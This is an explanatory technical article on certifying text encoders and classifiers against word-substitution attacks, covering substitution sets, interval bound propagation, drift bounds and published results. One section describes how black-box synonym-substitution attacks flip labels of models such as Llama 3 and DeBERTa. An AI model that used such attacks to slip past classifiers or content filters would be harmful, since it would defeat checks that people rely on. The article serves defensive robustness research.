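# Certified robustness of text encoders to word substitutions, and its use in downstream checks

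## What a robustness certificate for a text encoder says

A text encoder maps a text to a vector called its embedding, typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, and search engines, document filters and classifiers rely on this. A robustness certificate for an encoder is a proof that any word replacements from a set declared beforehand will leave the embedding unchanged, or move it by at most a stated amount.

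The later step is often a classification head, a small final layer that turns the embedding into one score per label ("positive", "negative"). The system outputs the label with the highest score. Other systems use no labels and compare two embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product.

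Suppose the embedding of a 20-word query has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with a document's stored vector, and the system accepts documents at 0.75 or above. The document passes by 0.09, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it would still pass if another user replaced two of the query's words with near-synonyms. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) starts from the same concern, that a similarity of 0.84 means little if a paraphrase of the query yields 0.71. At 0.71, the system in this example would reject the document.

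### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A word-substitution attack searches for replacements that change the model's decision but preserve the meaning for a human reader. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, describe the usual method. The attacker removes words or stretches of text and measures how far the model's confidence falls, to find the word that most affects the decision. The attacker then tries synonyms for that word, keeps the most damaging one and, if the label has not changed, moves on to the next word. The attacker only needs to query the model and read its output probabilities, so the attack works without access to the weights.

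On IMDB film reviews, variants of this recipe flipped 97 to 100 percent of the labels that Llama 3, a language model from 2024, had got right, and about 70 percent of those that the encoder DeBERTa had got right. A successful attack took roughly 300 to 600 queries and usually changed about a tenth of the words. DeBERTa did worse on Yelp reviews, where the attacks flipped at least 95 percent of its correct labels. Attacks can also succeed with less information. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the final label and make up to 100 queries, and their method still beat seven earlier attacks of that type on a range of encoders and small language models. Sometimes changing a single word is enough: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review beginning "I've finally found a movie worse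 than", which the paper's classifier correctly marked as negative until "discovered" replaced "found".

An attacker can run the same search against the 20-word query, using the similarity instead of the label's probability. Suppose the search tries a thousand variants and the similarity never falls below 0.78. This doesn't establish that the query is robust, because a thousand variants may be a very small sample. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word. If every word of the query has eight, each position has nine options including the original word, so there are 9²⁰ possible texts, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Encoding them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years.

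The example allows at most two replacements, so the possible texts are the original, 20 × 8 = 160 with one word replaced, and 190 × 64 = 12,160 with two, or 12,321 in all. Running the encoder on every one of them gives a valid certificate. This soon becomes impractical with more replacements or longer texts. Allowing five replacements in the same query already gives more than half a billion texts, and most documents are longer than a query. For IMDB reviews with every word open to substitution, Jia and colleagues put the median number of texts at 10³¹.

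Checking every possible substitution, where that is feasible, shows how much an attack can miss. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a sentiment classifier on adversarial examples and then attacked it with up to three typing errors per sentence. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent under the attack but 25.8 percent when they checked every possible combination of errors, so for about half of the test sentences the attack had missed a damaging change. With synonyms instead of typing errors, the gap was much smaller, 76.8 against 74.6 percent. The number of variants probably explains most of this difference, since no sentence had more than 5,136 variants with synonyms, while some had over 1.4 million with typing errors. Even with synonyms, the attack missed simple changes that flipped the prediction,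 such as "rarely gives" for "rarely provides". *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that an attack can show that adversarial inputs are present but never that they are absent.

### Certificate, soundness and margin

The substitution set S(x) of an original text x is the declared set of texts that the allowed replacements can produce, including x itself. A certificate is a proof that some property of the encoder's output holds for every text in S(x). Some methods establish the property only at a stated confidence, and their results are also called certificates. A certificate does not cover texts outside S(x). For example, if the declared set allows only synonym replacements, the certificate does not cover a text in which a user has reordered the sentence or added a "not".

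A certification method is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that refuses every input is sound. Ideally, a method is also complete, meaning that it certifies every input that is robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, that this is rarely practical because complete verification is NP-complete. The known complete methods can take exponentially long in the worst case and do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Practical methods instead compute a pessimistic bound on the worst case and issue a certificate if that bound is acceptable. When they refuse, either a damaging substitution exists or the bound was too loose to show that none does.

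Whether the pessimistic figure is acceptable depends on the margin, the distance between a score and the value at which the decision would change. For the query, the margin is 0.09. For a classifier, it is the gap between the scores of the predicted label and the runner-up. Li and colleagues frame the problem as finding the smallest gap anywhere in the permitted region. If that minimum is above zero, the label cannot change. A method that cannot find the minimum exactly can still prove that it is above zero.

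The standard measure for comparing methods is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies, at a given size of change. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. These limits can be far apart. For example, one IMDB classifier from Jia and colleagues had 35.2 percent accuracy under attack and 0.3 percent certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is meaningful only for a stated substitution set, because almost any model scores higher with a smaller set.

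*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) counts a model as certified robust on a sentence only if it gives the true label for every permitted variant. That definition suits a test set, where the true labels are known. In use, the true label is unknown, so the certificate guarantees only that the output will be the same for every text in S(x). If the model's label for the original sentence is wrong, it is wrong for all of them.

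### Three different guarantees

Researchers use "certified robustness" for at least three properties, and a certificate for one may not help a later step that needs another. In the table, F is the predicted label, s a score, E the encoder, and x′ any text in S(x).

| Guarantee | What holds for every x′ | Later steps that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The label does not change | F(x′) = F(x) | A rule or routing step that reads only the label |
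| A score stays in an interval | a ≤ s(x′) ≤ b | A threshold on that score; a ranking, if every competing score has an interval |
| The embedding stays within distance R | ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ R | Thresholds and rankings against any stored vector; a further layer whose sensitivity is known |

Much of the work on text certifies labels and often measures the size of a change by the number of words changed. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, applies smoothing to large language models and certifies that the label stays the same for any rewrite that differs from the original in at most d positions. This is of little direct help for the 20-word query. One could treat "accept" and "reject" as labels and certify "accept", but the result would apply to only one document and one threshold. A fixed label also does not determine the embedding, because the region of vectors that a classification head maps to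 "positive" can be very large, and the embedding may move far within it without changing the label.

A score interval gives more information. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) obtains one by computing a number Mᵢⱼ that limits how fast output i can change as input coordinate j changes. If the replacements shift each coordinate j by δⱼ, output i stays between Fᵢ(x) − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| and Fᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|, where Fᵢ is the i-th output score. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a quadratic term to account for changes in the sensitivity itself, and gets tighter guarantees. If such a method showed that the similarity between the query and a document stays between 0.77 and 0.90, the document would pass for every wording of the query in the set. If the interval were 0.72 to 0.93, the document might or might not pass. Neither interval would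 provide any information about the next document in the store.

The distance R, or drift bound, applies to all documents at once. Koomullil shows that when all the vectors have length 1, the similarity to any stored vector can change by at most R. A drift bound of 0.05 is small enough to settle the example, since the similarity cannot then fall below 0.79, but a bound of 0.20 is not. Conversely, if a paraphrase lowers the similarity from 0.84 to 0.71, the embedding has moved by at least 0.13, so no sound method can return an R below 0.13 for a set that contains this paraphrase.

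A drift bound R thus yields a score interval, and a score interval that excludes the threshold yields a fixed decision. Going from a fixed decision to a score interval, or from a score interval to a drift bound, needs further argument. Computing the interval directly for one score is sometimes better than using R, because R has to allow for movement in every direction, including directions that hardly affect the similarity to the document in question. The direct interval can therefore settle a case that R leaves open. A small R also doesn't show that an encoder is good. Koomullil gives the extreme example of an encoder that maps every text to the same vector, which makes it useless even though its drift is zero.

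### Proof, or a stated confidence

Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic. If a permitted substitution changes the outcome, a deterministic method never issues a certificate, and a probabilistic method issues one with probability at most α, a small number chosen in advance. Li and colleagues give 99.9 percent as an example of the confidence level, 1 − α, and Ye and colleagues mention a significance level, α, of 1 percent. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, put the typical chance of a wrong certificate at 0.01 percent and note that probabilistic methods are, strictly speaking, not sound.

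A certificate at 99.9 percent confidence applies to all of the substitutions, not to 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 0.1 percent (α = 0.001) is the chance that the method's random sampling led it to certify an input it should have refused. This hardly matters for a single query, but across a million queries that are in fact not robust, it permits about a thousand false certificates on average. Any later step that treats the bound as a fact should therefore keep track of α.

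Probabilistic certificates for text come mostly from randomized smoothing, which replaces the model with the average or majority of its outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. The certificate applies only to this smoothed model, not to the original network. Deterministic certificates can be wrong because their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius, which is the size of change up to which the label provably stays the same, from the candidate radius that a program computes. If rounding makes the candidate radius too large, the reported certificate can be false even though the theorem is correct.

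### From images to text

Certification began with images, where any small change to the pixel values produces another image and the permitted changes form a continuous region. Sentences are discrete, and Casadio and colleagues stress that most points between two sentence embeddings correspond to no sentence. In 2019, Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London adapted interval bound propagation from images to word substitutions. This method computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. In 2020, Ye and colleagues used a form of randomized smoothing that treats the model as a black box and so could handle BERT, then the standard pretrained encoder.

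The steps are the same for every family of methods. First, someone specifies which words may replace which, and how many may be replaced at once. A method then bounds the encoder's output over all the texts these substitutions can produce. If the method guarantees only the label but the next step uses the vector, a further argument must turn the label guarantee into a bound on the vector's drift. The downstream check then compares the bound with the margin of its threshold, ranking or rule, which for the query means comparing R with 0.09. Recording the bound lets a program repeat the comparison without trusting whoever first made it. The last step is to judge whether the guarantee justifies the loss of accuracy and the added computing time.

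## Declaring which word changes are allowed

How useful the guarantee is depends largely on the declared substitution set. A larger set can cover more of the wordings people use, but it is harder to certify, and if it is too large it will include texts for which the output should change. The main ways to define the set are a synonym table, a cap on the number of changed words, a limit on edit distance, and a region in the vector space.

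### Synonym tables

Most work on word substitution uses a table that lists the allowed replacements for each word. The table is usually built from word vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Word vectors alone give poor synonyms, because "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts. Jia and colleagues therefore used counter-fitted vectors, in which antonyms lie far apart. Their table gives each word up to eight substitutes, chosen as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. These vectors only define the table, and the classifier uses different ones. Seven years later, Bouri and colleagues still define the allowed substitutes as the nearest neighbours within a distance limit.

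Such a table ignores context, so Jia and colleagues added a filter. A language model scores the passage from six words before the replaced word to six words after it, once with the original word and once with the substitute. If the substitute lowers the natural log-probability by more than 5 (a factor of about 150 in probability), the filter rejects it. Because the filter tests each substitute with all the other words unchanged, two substitutes that pass separately can still read badly together.

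They also fixed the allowed substitutes based on the original sentence. In the earlier attack they built on, each change affected which further changes were possible, and the attacker could replace the same word repeatedly, so the meaning could drift. To test how far it could drift, they grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

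Another 24,389 words, about half the vocabulary, had no neighbours. Eight substitutes per word is therefore a maximum, and the words in a real query will often have far fewer. If only ten of the 20 words had substitutes, four each, the set with at most two replacements would contain 1 + 40 + 720 = 761 texts instead of 12,321.

A model can learn to get high certified accuracy by relying on words that have no substitutes in the table, but this gives no protection against an attacker who changes those words. Jia and colleagues partly addressed this by deleting every word outside the table's vocabulary from the film reviews before giving them to the model.

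Ye and colleagues also require that if A is a synonym of B, then B is a synonym of A. Nearest-neighbour lists do not guarantee this, since a common word can be among the eight nearest neighbours of a rare word while the rare word is not among the common word's eight. Anyone who needs a symmetric table has to add the missing entries or remove the one-sided ones.

### A list of variants is not the full set

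A finite list is a much simpler declaration. Someone writes 25 paraphrases of the query, the encoder runs on each, and the largest distance from the original embedding is an exact drift bound for those 25 texts. The paraphrases can differ in vocabulary, word order or length. Koomullil builds a formally checked certificate on a declared family of this kind.

The result covers only the texts on the list. The query has 12,320 variants besides the original, so a list of 25 leaves 12,295 unchecked. Suppose that 1 percent of the variants, about 123, push the similarity below 0.75. A random list of 25 would miss all of them about 78 percent of the time. Even if all 25 pass, the share of damaging variants could still be as high as 11 percent, or nearly 1,400 texts, at 95 percent confidence. These figures apply to a random sample, but people tend to write down the paraphrases that come to mind first.

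Testing all 160 single replacements would not be enough either. Suppose two of them each lower the similarity by 0.05, to 0.79. The query passes with either replacement alone, but if their effects add up, it scores 0.74 with both and the system rejects the document.

Training on sampled variants has a similar weakness. The IMDB classifier that kept 35.2 percent accuracy under attack had seen four random variants of each training review. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 variants per review and still could not reach high accuracy under attack, which is unsurprising given how many variants a review has. A listed set is a good declaration as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee about synonyms in general.

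### Any word, or any edit

One can also drop the table and limit only how many words change. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, favor this approach, arguing that a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. Their definition lets a word change to a synonym, a misspelling such as "fo0tba1l", or anything else.

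This makes the set much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word query has about 475 billion variants with two words replaced. More importantly, many of these variants differ in meaning. Replacing one word turns "a good film" into "a terrible film", and a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be robust to that change. The cap therefore suits texts in which many words point to the same label, such as a long news article whose topic is clear from any half of it. It works poorly for search queries, because two replacements can turn a search for flights from Paris to London into one for flights from Rome to Madrid, and the embedding should change when that happens.

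Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A distance of 1 allows adding "not", which can reverse a text's meaning. A distance of 2 allows moving a word, since that takes one deletion and one insertion.

The declaration can also restrict which edit operations the attacker may use. *RS-Del* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who can substitute and insert but not delete. The declaration must also state the unit of editing, because replacing "found" with "discovered" is one edit if the unit is a word and eight if it is a character.

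Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions need not weaken the guarantee. In the smoothing method of *CERT-ED* (2024), the bound for r edits is lowest when all r are substitutions, so the certified number of edits stays the same. Edit distance has been harder to certify with deterministic methods. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) limit how much a convolutional classifier's output can change per edit, which lets them compute the certified distance from the margin in a single run of the model. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, they verified 38.80 percent accuracy at distance 1 and 13.93 percent at distance 2.

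### Regions of vector space

The remaining option is to define the set geometrically, as all vectors within some distance of the original word or sentence vectors. Methods from image certification apply directly to such a region, but it may not contain the texts that matter.

Interval bound propagation also uses a region, but builds it from the synonym table. It draws a box around the vectors of a word and its listed substitutes, so every substitute is inside. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, which can make the bound looser but never unsound. If the region is chosen before the words, someone has to check that it contains the relevant ones.

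Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) do make this check in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*. They wanted to show that gendered words do not affect a model that predicts, from census records written out as sentences, whether a person earns more than $50,000. They first trained the word vectors so that gendered words lay close together. Then, for each sentence, they searched for the largest radius ε such that moving every word vector by up to ε in each coordinate provably leaves the label unchanged. If every related word lies within ε of the word it could replace, no combination of these replacements can change the label.

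The check succeeded for 90 percent of 50 sentences on a model with eight transformer blocks and 12 percent on one with ten, although both models were 88 percent accurate. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper model was less fair or only harder to verify. The success rate was 50 percent for a three-block model that detects toxic comments. For the gender test, Chen and colleagues counted the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female" in the trained vector space as gender-related, so the test would miss any gendered word that training had not placed close to them.

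### The embedding gap

The problem is more serious with sentence vectors, because no function maps a vector back to a sentence. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between verified regions and the sentences they are supposed to represent. A region may contain hardly any real sentences besides the one at its centre, or it may contain sentences that mean something else.

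Casadio and colleagues measured both effects with a pipeline they implemented in a tool called ANTONIO. It generates variants of each sentence using typing errors, word-level changes such as deletion and reordering, and paraphrases from a language model. An encoder embeds the variants, and the tool draws a box around the resulting vectors, rotating it to fit them more tightly. They call this box a semantic subspace, and they call a cube of fixed size around a single sentence vector a geometric subspace. A verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier, which takes the embedding as input, gives the same label everywhere in the box.

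The experiments used two datasets in which a missed case could do harm. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the speaker is a machine. The other dataset has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. The table gives results for the classifier without robust training. The last column is the share of newly generated variants that fell inside any box, including boxes the verifier could not prove.

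| Region around each sentence | Dataset | Regions verified | Generated variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ±0.005 | Robot | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube, ±0.005 | Medical | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ±0.05 | Robot | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Cube, ±0.05 | Medical | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around word-level variants | Robot | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Box around paraphrases | Medical | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes around medical queries contained only 10 of 11,209 variants, so despite their excellent results in the third column, the proof covered almost nothing that a person would write. The larger cubes contained many more variants, but the verifier could prove hardly any of these cubes. On the medical data, boxes shaped by real paraphrases did much better than cubes that held about as many variants. On the robot data, the verifier proved few boxes of either kind, though Marabou, a more precise verifier,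 raised the share of word-level boxes proved to 11.69 percent.

Training the classifier on the worst points in each box helped further, as did discarding variants whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. In the best configuration, the verifier proved 73.47 percent of the medical boxes and 21.89 percent of the robot boxes. These proven boxes contained 70.6 percent of the generated medical variants and 21.65 percent of the robot ones. The same tools also generated the variants used to shape the boxes, so these percentages may well be lower for sentences from real users.

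Sentences with the wrong meaning were rare. At most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes, and none of the 989 medical ones, contained a sentence from the other class. One such sentence, found among the questions about being a robot, was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?"

These proofs cover only the classifier that reads the embedding. They do not bound how far the embedding moves when the text changes, and that bound is necessary for the 20-word query. A region of radius 0.09 around the query's embedding is safe with any encoder, but it is useful only once someone shows which rewordings land inside it.

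### Replacements that change the meaning

A certificate treats all texts in the substitution set as if they should get the same output. If the table lists a synonym that changes the meaning, the certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues give the example of natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing "good" with "best" is harmless in most film reviews, but in inference it can change the correct answer.

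In the attacks that Jia and colleagues ran on film reviews, some of the replacements their table allowed were fine, such as "finest" for "best". Others were odd ("handsome movie" for "beautiful movie") or ungrammatical ("captures phrases" for "catch phrases"), and a few changed the meaning ("unthinkable" for "incredible"). The overall sentiment is still obvious in most of these reviews because dozens of other words express it. A 20-word search query has much less redundancy, so a table that works for sentiment may be too permissive for search.

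Paraphrases from language models can change a sentence's label more often than rule-based changes do. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For the robot questions, they judged that 20 and 24 percent of the paraphrases by Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, no longer fitted the original label. For rule-based changes to characters and words, the figures were about 1 and 5 percent. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed, so these rates are rough. Some of Vicuna's paraphrases kept the meaning but used wording no patient would type, such as "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!" for "Hair loss!"

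A stricter table reduces such errors but leaves out more genuine synonyms. To check a table for a particular application, people can read a sample of the permitted texts, including some with the maximum number of replacements, and count how many should get a different output than the original text.

### Words and tokens

The early certified models took one vector per word as input, so replacing a word changed one vector. Current encoders split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. If "doctor" is one token and "physician" is two, replacing the first with the second lengthens the input and shifts every later token by one position. Exhaustive checking and other methods that treat the model as a black box still work, because they only run the encoder on complete texts. A method that propagates bounds from fixed positions must handle the different lengths separately or allow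 only substitutes with the same number of tokens.

The other solution is to declare the changes on tokens. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests the compilers that prepare neural networks for particular hardware, does this for BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. It keeps the number of tokens fixed and replaces each token, with a set probability, by one of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. This is convenient for the method but makes the guarantee harder to interpret, because replacing a word fragment with a neighbour may produce a string that is not a word, and an ordinary synonym with a different number of tokens is excluded.

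### Attackers with a different table

Attackers don't have to use the defender's synonym table. Zeng and colleagues note that existing attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, generate substitutes with BERT during the attack, or misspell words. Bouri and colleagues, who use a table themselves, say it is often unrealistic to assume the defender has access to the attacker's synonyms.

A defender who keeps the table can enlarge it, but this loosens the bounds and adds more bad synonyms, and an attacker can still use words outside it. A cap on the number of changed words avoids this problem, and smoothing methods that randomly mask or delete words can certify it without a table. A limit on edit distance also covers added and missing words. But both limits allow replacements that reverse the meaning, so they certify fewer inputs or only small numbers of changes. With a geometric region,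 the defender can't say in advance which attacks are covered, but can test each incoming text by embedding it and checking whether the vector lies in a verified region. Casadio and colleagues suggest using their boxes this way to filter inputs to a chatbot.

How much this matters depends on who writes the text. If the concern with the 20-word query is that honest users choose different words, nobody is deliberately looking for words outside the table. Allowing eight substitutes per word and at most two replacements is then reasonable, provided the substitutes are words that users would choose. If someone gains from getting a document accepted or rejected, the certificate still holds for all 12,321 texts, but the attacker will look for a text outside that set.

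## Bounding the output with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every value in the network, which bounds an encoder's output over a whole substitution set without running the encoder on every text in it. For an ordinary network, these ranges are usually too wide to be useful. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that training can make them narrow. Most certified training still relies on IBP.

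### One pass through a small network

For each word in the text, IBP starts from the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of that word and its permitted substitutes.

Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, and "cheap" is at (0.3, 0.1). Its substitutes "inexpensive" and "affordable" are at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.1). The smallest box containing all three vectors runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in x₁ and from −0.1 to 0.3 in x₂.

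An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The rule for it is simplest if each range has a centre μ and a radius r, which is half its width:

- new centre = Wμ + b
- new radius = |W| r, where |W| is the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value

The absolute values are necessary because a negative weight reverses a range but does not make it narrower. Most activation functions never decrease as their input increases, so IBP applies them to both ends of the range. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Average pooling, which averages the values at all word positions, is affine, so it follows the affine rule. For max pooling, IBP takes the largest lower limit as the new lower limit and the largest upper limit as the new upper limit.

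The small network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, applies relu to both, and combines the results into the margin between two labels:

margin = 2 relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
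| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.6 |
| margin | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.2 to 1.8 |

The lower bound on the margin is −0.2, which is below zero, so IBP can't rule out a change of label and provides no certificate.

The input is in fact safe. The sum x₁ + x₂ is positive everywhere in the box, so where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2, which has a minimum of 0.1 at the corner (0.2, −0.1). Where x₁ is less than x₂, the margin is always above 1. The true minimum over the box is therefore 0.1, so the label can't change.

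IBP got −0.2 by combining the smallest possible x₁ + x₂ with the largest possible x₁ − x₂. These can't occur together, because the smallest sum requires x₁ = 0.2 and the largest difference requires x₁ = 0.5. After computing the two ranges, IBP no longer tracks that both depend on x₁.

The box itself loosens the bound further, because there is no word at the corner (0.2, −0.1). The margins at the three permitted words are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4, so the smallest is 0.4. The smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.1, and the interval calculation gives a lower bound of −0.2.

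Some of this looseness is easy to avoid. If the two relu outputs are h₁ and h₂, the labels' scores might be 3h₁ + 0.2 and h₁ + h₂. Bounded separately, the first score is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 1.4, so the margin could be as low as −0.9. Subtracting the scores before applying the ranges gives 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.2, which is at least −0.2. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the comparison for this reason.

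The same approach works for more complicated networks if each operation has an interval rule. Jia and colleagues derived the rules for recurrent networks and attention layers. The product of two intervals lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products of their endpoints. In a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, an item's share is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits.

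A full pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice, regardless of how many texts the set contains. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds for one of their film-review classifiers, while attacking the same reviews took over 3 hours.

### From the last box to a drift bound

For an encoder, IBP can stop at the embedding instead of continuing to a label. The last box then gives a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ for each coordinate j. If the original text has the value eⱼ there, no permitted text can move that coordinate by more than

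dⱼ = max(uⱼ − eⱼ, eⱼ − lⱼ),

and the drift bound is R = √(Σⱼ dⱼ²). This holds for every text in the substitution set because all their embeddings lie in the box. The distances start from the original embedding, not from the centre of the box, since the two usually differ.

The 20-word query needs an R of at most 0.09. If the embedding has 768 coordinates and each can move equally far, each may move by at most 0.09/√768, or about 0.0032. The coordinates of a vector of length 1 are typically around 0.036 in size, so IBP has to bound each coordinate's movement to about 9 percent of its typical size. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so an R of 2 or more gives no information.

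If the encoder scales its output to length 1, the calculation has to include that step. For example, suppose the unscaled embedding has length 10 and IBP shows that it moves by at most 0.5. Its direction can then turn by at most arcsin(0.05), so the scaled embedding moves by at most about 0.05.

The last box can also directly bound the change in similarity to a single document. The dot product with a stored vector v is another affine operation, so the similarity changes by at most Σⱼ |vⱼ| dⱼ. If v has length 1, this bound is never more than R, and it can be much smaller if v is close to zero in the uncertain coordinates. A system that compares the query with only a few documents should compute this bound for each of them, and use R when there are too many.

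### How the looseness compounds

Each layer treats every point in the previous layer's box as possible. Any excess width therefore carries over into the next layer, which adds more.

A layer that computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 preserves all distances, so it never enlarges a set of points. It turns a square of radius 1 into a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around the tilted square has radius √2. A second identical layer reverses the first, so the true set is the original square again, but the interval radius is now 2. The interval radius doubles with every two layers, reaching 64 after 12 layers and 4,096 after 24.

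Real layers aren't this regular, but they also mix positive and negative weights, so the true effects of a change partly cancel, while in |W| r they always add up. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with few layers and expected the bounds to be looser for deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

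Splitting the box into smaller boxes can make a proof possible. In the small network, dividing the range of x₁ at 0.275 and 0.35 gives three boxes with interval minimums of 0.025, 0.1 and 0.1. All three are positive, so the input is safe. Complete verifiers often work this way, but they do not scale to large networks. Linear relaxation instead reduces the loss of precision by bounding each value with linear functions of the input rather than constants.

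### Limiting how many words change

The box for a whole text combines the boxes for its words, so it includes texts in which every word has changed. This matches the set that Jia and colleagues certified. For the query, where at most two words may change, the box is far too large. If the encoder averaged the word vectors and each vector could move by the same amount, the box would allow the average to move ten times as far as two replacements could.

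Huang and colleagues replaced the box at the input with a shape called a simplex. They started from all the texts with exactly one replacement, of which the query has 160. If p is the list of word vectors for one of these texts, x₀ the list for the original, and δ the number of replacements allowed, the corresponding corner of the simplex is

x₀ + δ(p − x₀).

With δ = 2, each corner other than the original text doubles the effect of one replacement. A text with two replaced words lies halfway between the two corners that double its replacements, so the simplex contains it. The method computes the first layer's output at each of the 161 corners, including the original text, uses the smallest and largest results as bounds on each output value, and continues with ordinary IBP.

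Suppose that at most two of the 20 words can be replaced, and that replacing any one of them can raise some first-layer value by up to 0.1. The box allows a rise of 2.0, but the simplex allows only 0.2, the true maximum. The simplex is less exact when some words can raise the value more than others. If one word can raise it by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.01, two replacements can raise it by at most 0.11, but the simplex still gives 0.2 and the box gives 0.29. The simplex helps only in the first layer because all later layers use boxes.

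Placing the vectors of synonyms closer together also tightens the bounds. When Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with counter-fitted vectors, which are built this way, the number of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2 percent, even though the network had no certified training.

### Training for narrow bounds

Certified training uses the interval bounds to train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the true label gets a low score. Certified training also computes the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the true label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. This worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any permitted text, so reducing it improves the guarantee for all permitted texts.

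In the small network, changing the weight of the second ReLU from −1 to −0.5 would raise the interval minimum from −0.2 to 0.1, so the network would pass the IBP check. Training makes many such changes, and the resulting network is more robust and easier to verify.

Jia and colleagues minimized (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss, with κ up to 0.8 for film reviews. A high κ favors networks whose output hardly depends on the input. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same output is trivially certified as robust.

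Training on the full boxes from the start often fails because the early bounds are too wide to guide the model well. Jia and colleagues therefore shrank each box towards the original word and gradually enlarged it to full size, over 40 passes through the training data for most of their film-review models. When they used full boxes from the start but still raised κ gradually, certified accuracy fell from 72.5 to 67.6 percent for a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words, and from 68.8 to 46.6 percent for a model that only averages the word vectors. Keeping κ fixed worked slightly better than raising it gradually.

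The tightness of the boxes also depends on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues passed the pretrained vectors through a small trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so the network could learn vectors that gave tight boxes. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2 percent certified accuracy.

### Results from 2019

On IMDB film reviews, with every word open to replacement, Jia and colleagues' convolutional network had 75.0 percent accuracy under attack after certified training, and IBP certified 74.2 percent. The two figures are so close that the attack had found nearly every weakness there was. The same network had only 8 percent accuracy under attack after normal training, and 35 percent after training on random variants. (The abstract that the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists for Jia and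 colleagues has 12 and 41 percent instead, but the proceedings paper gives the lower figures in both its text and its results table.)

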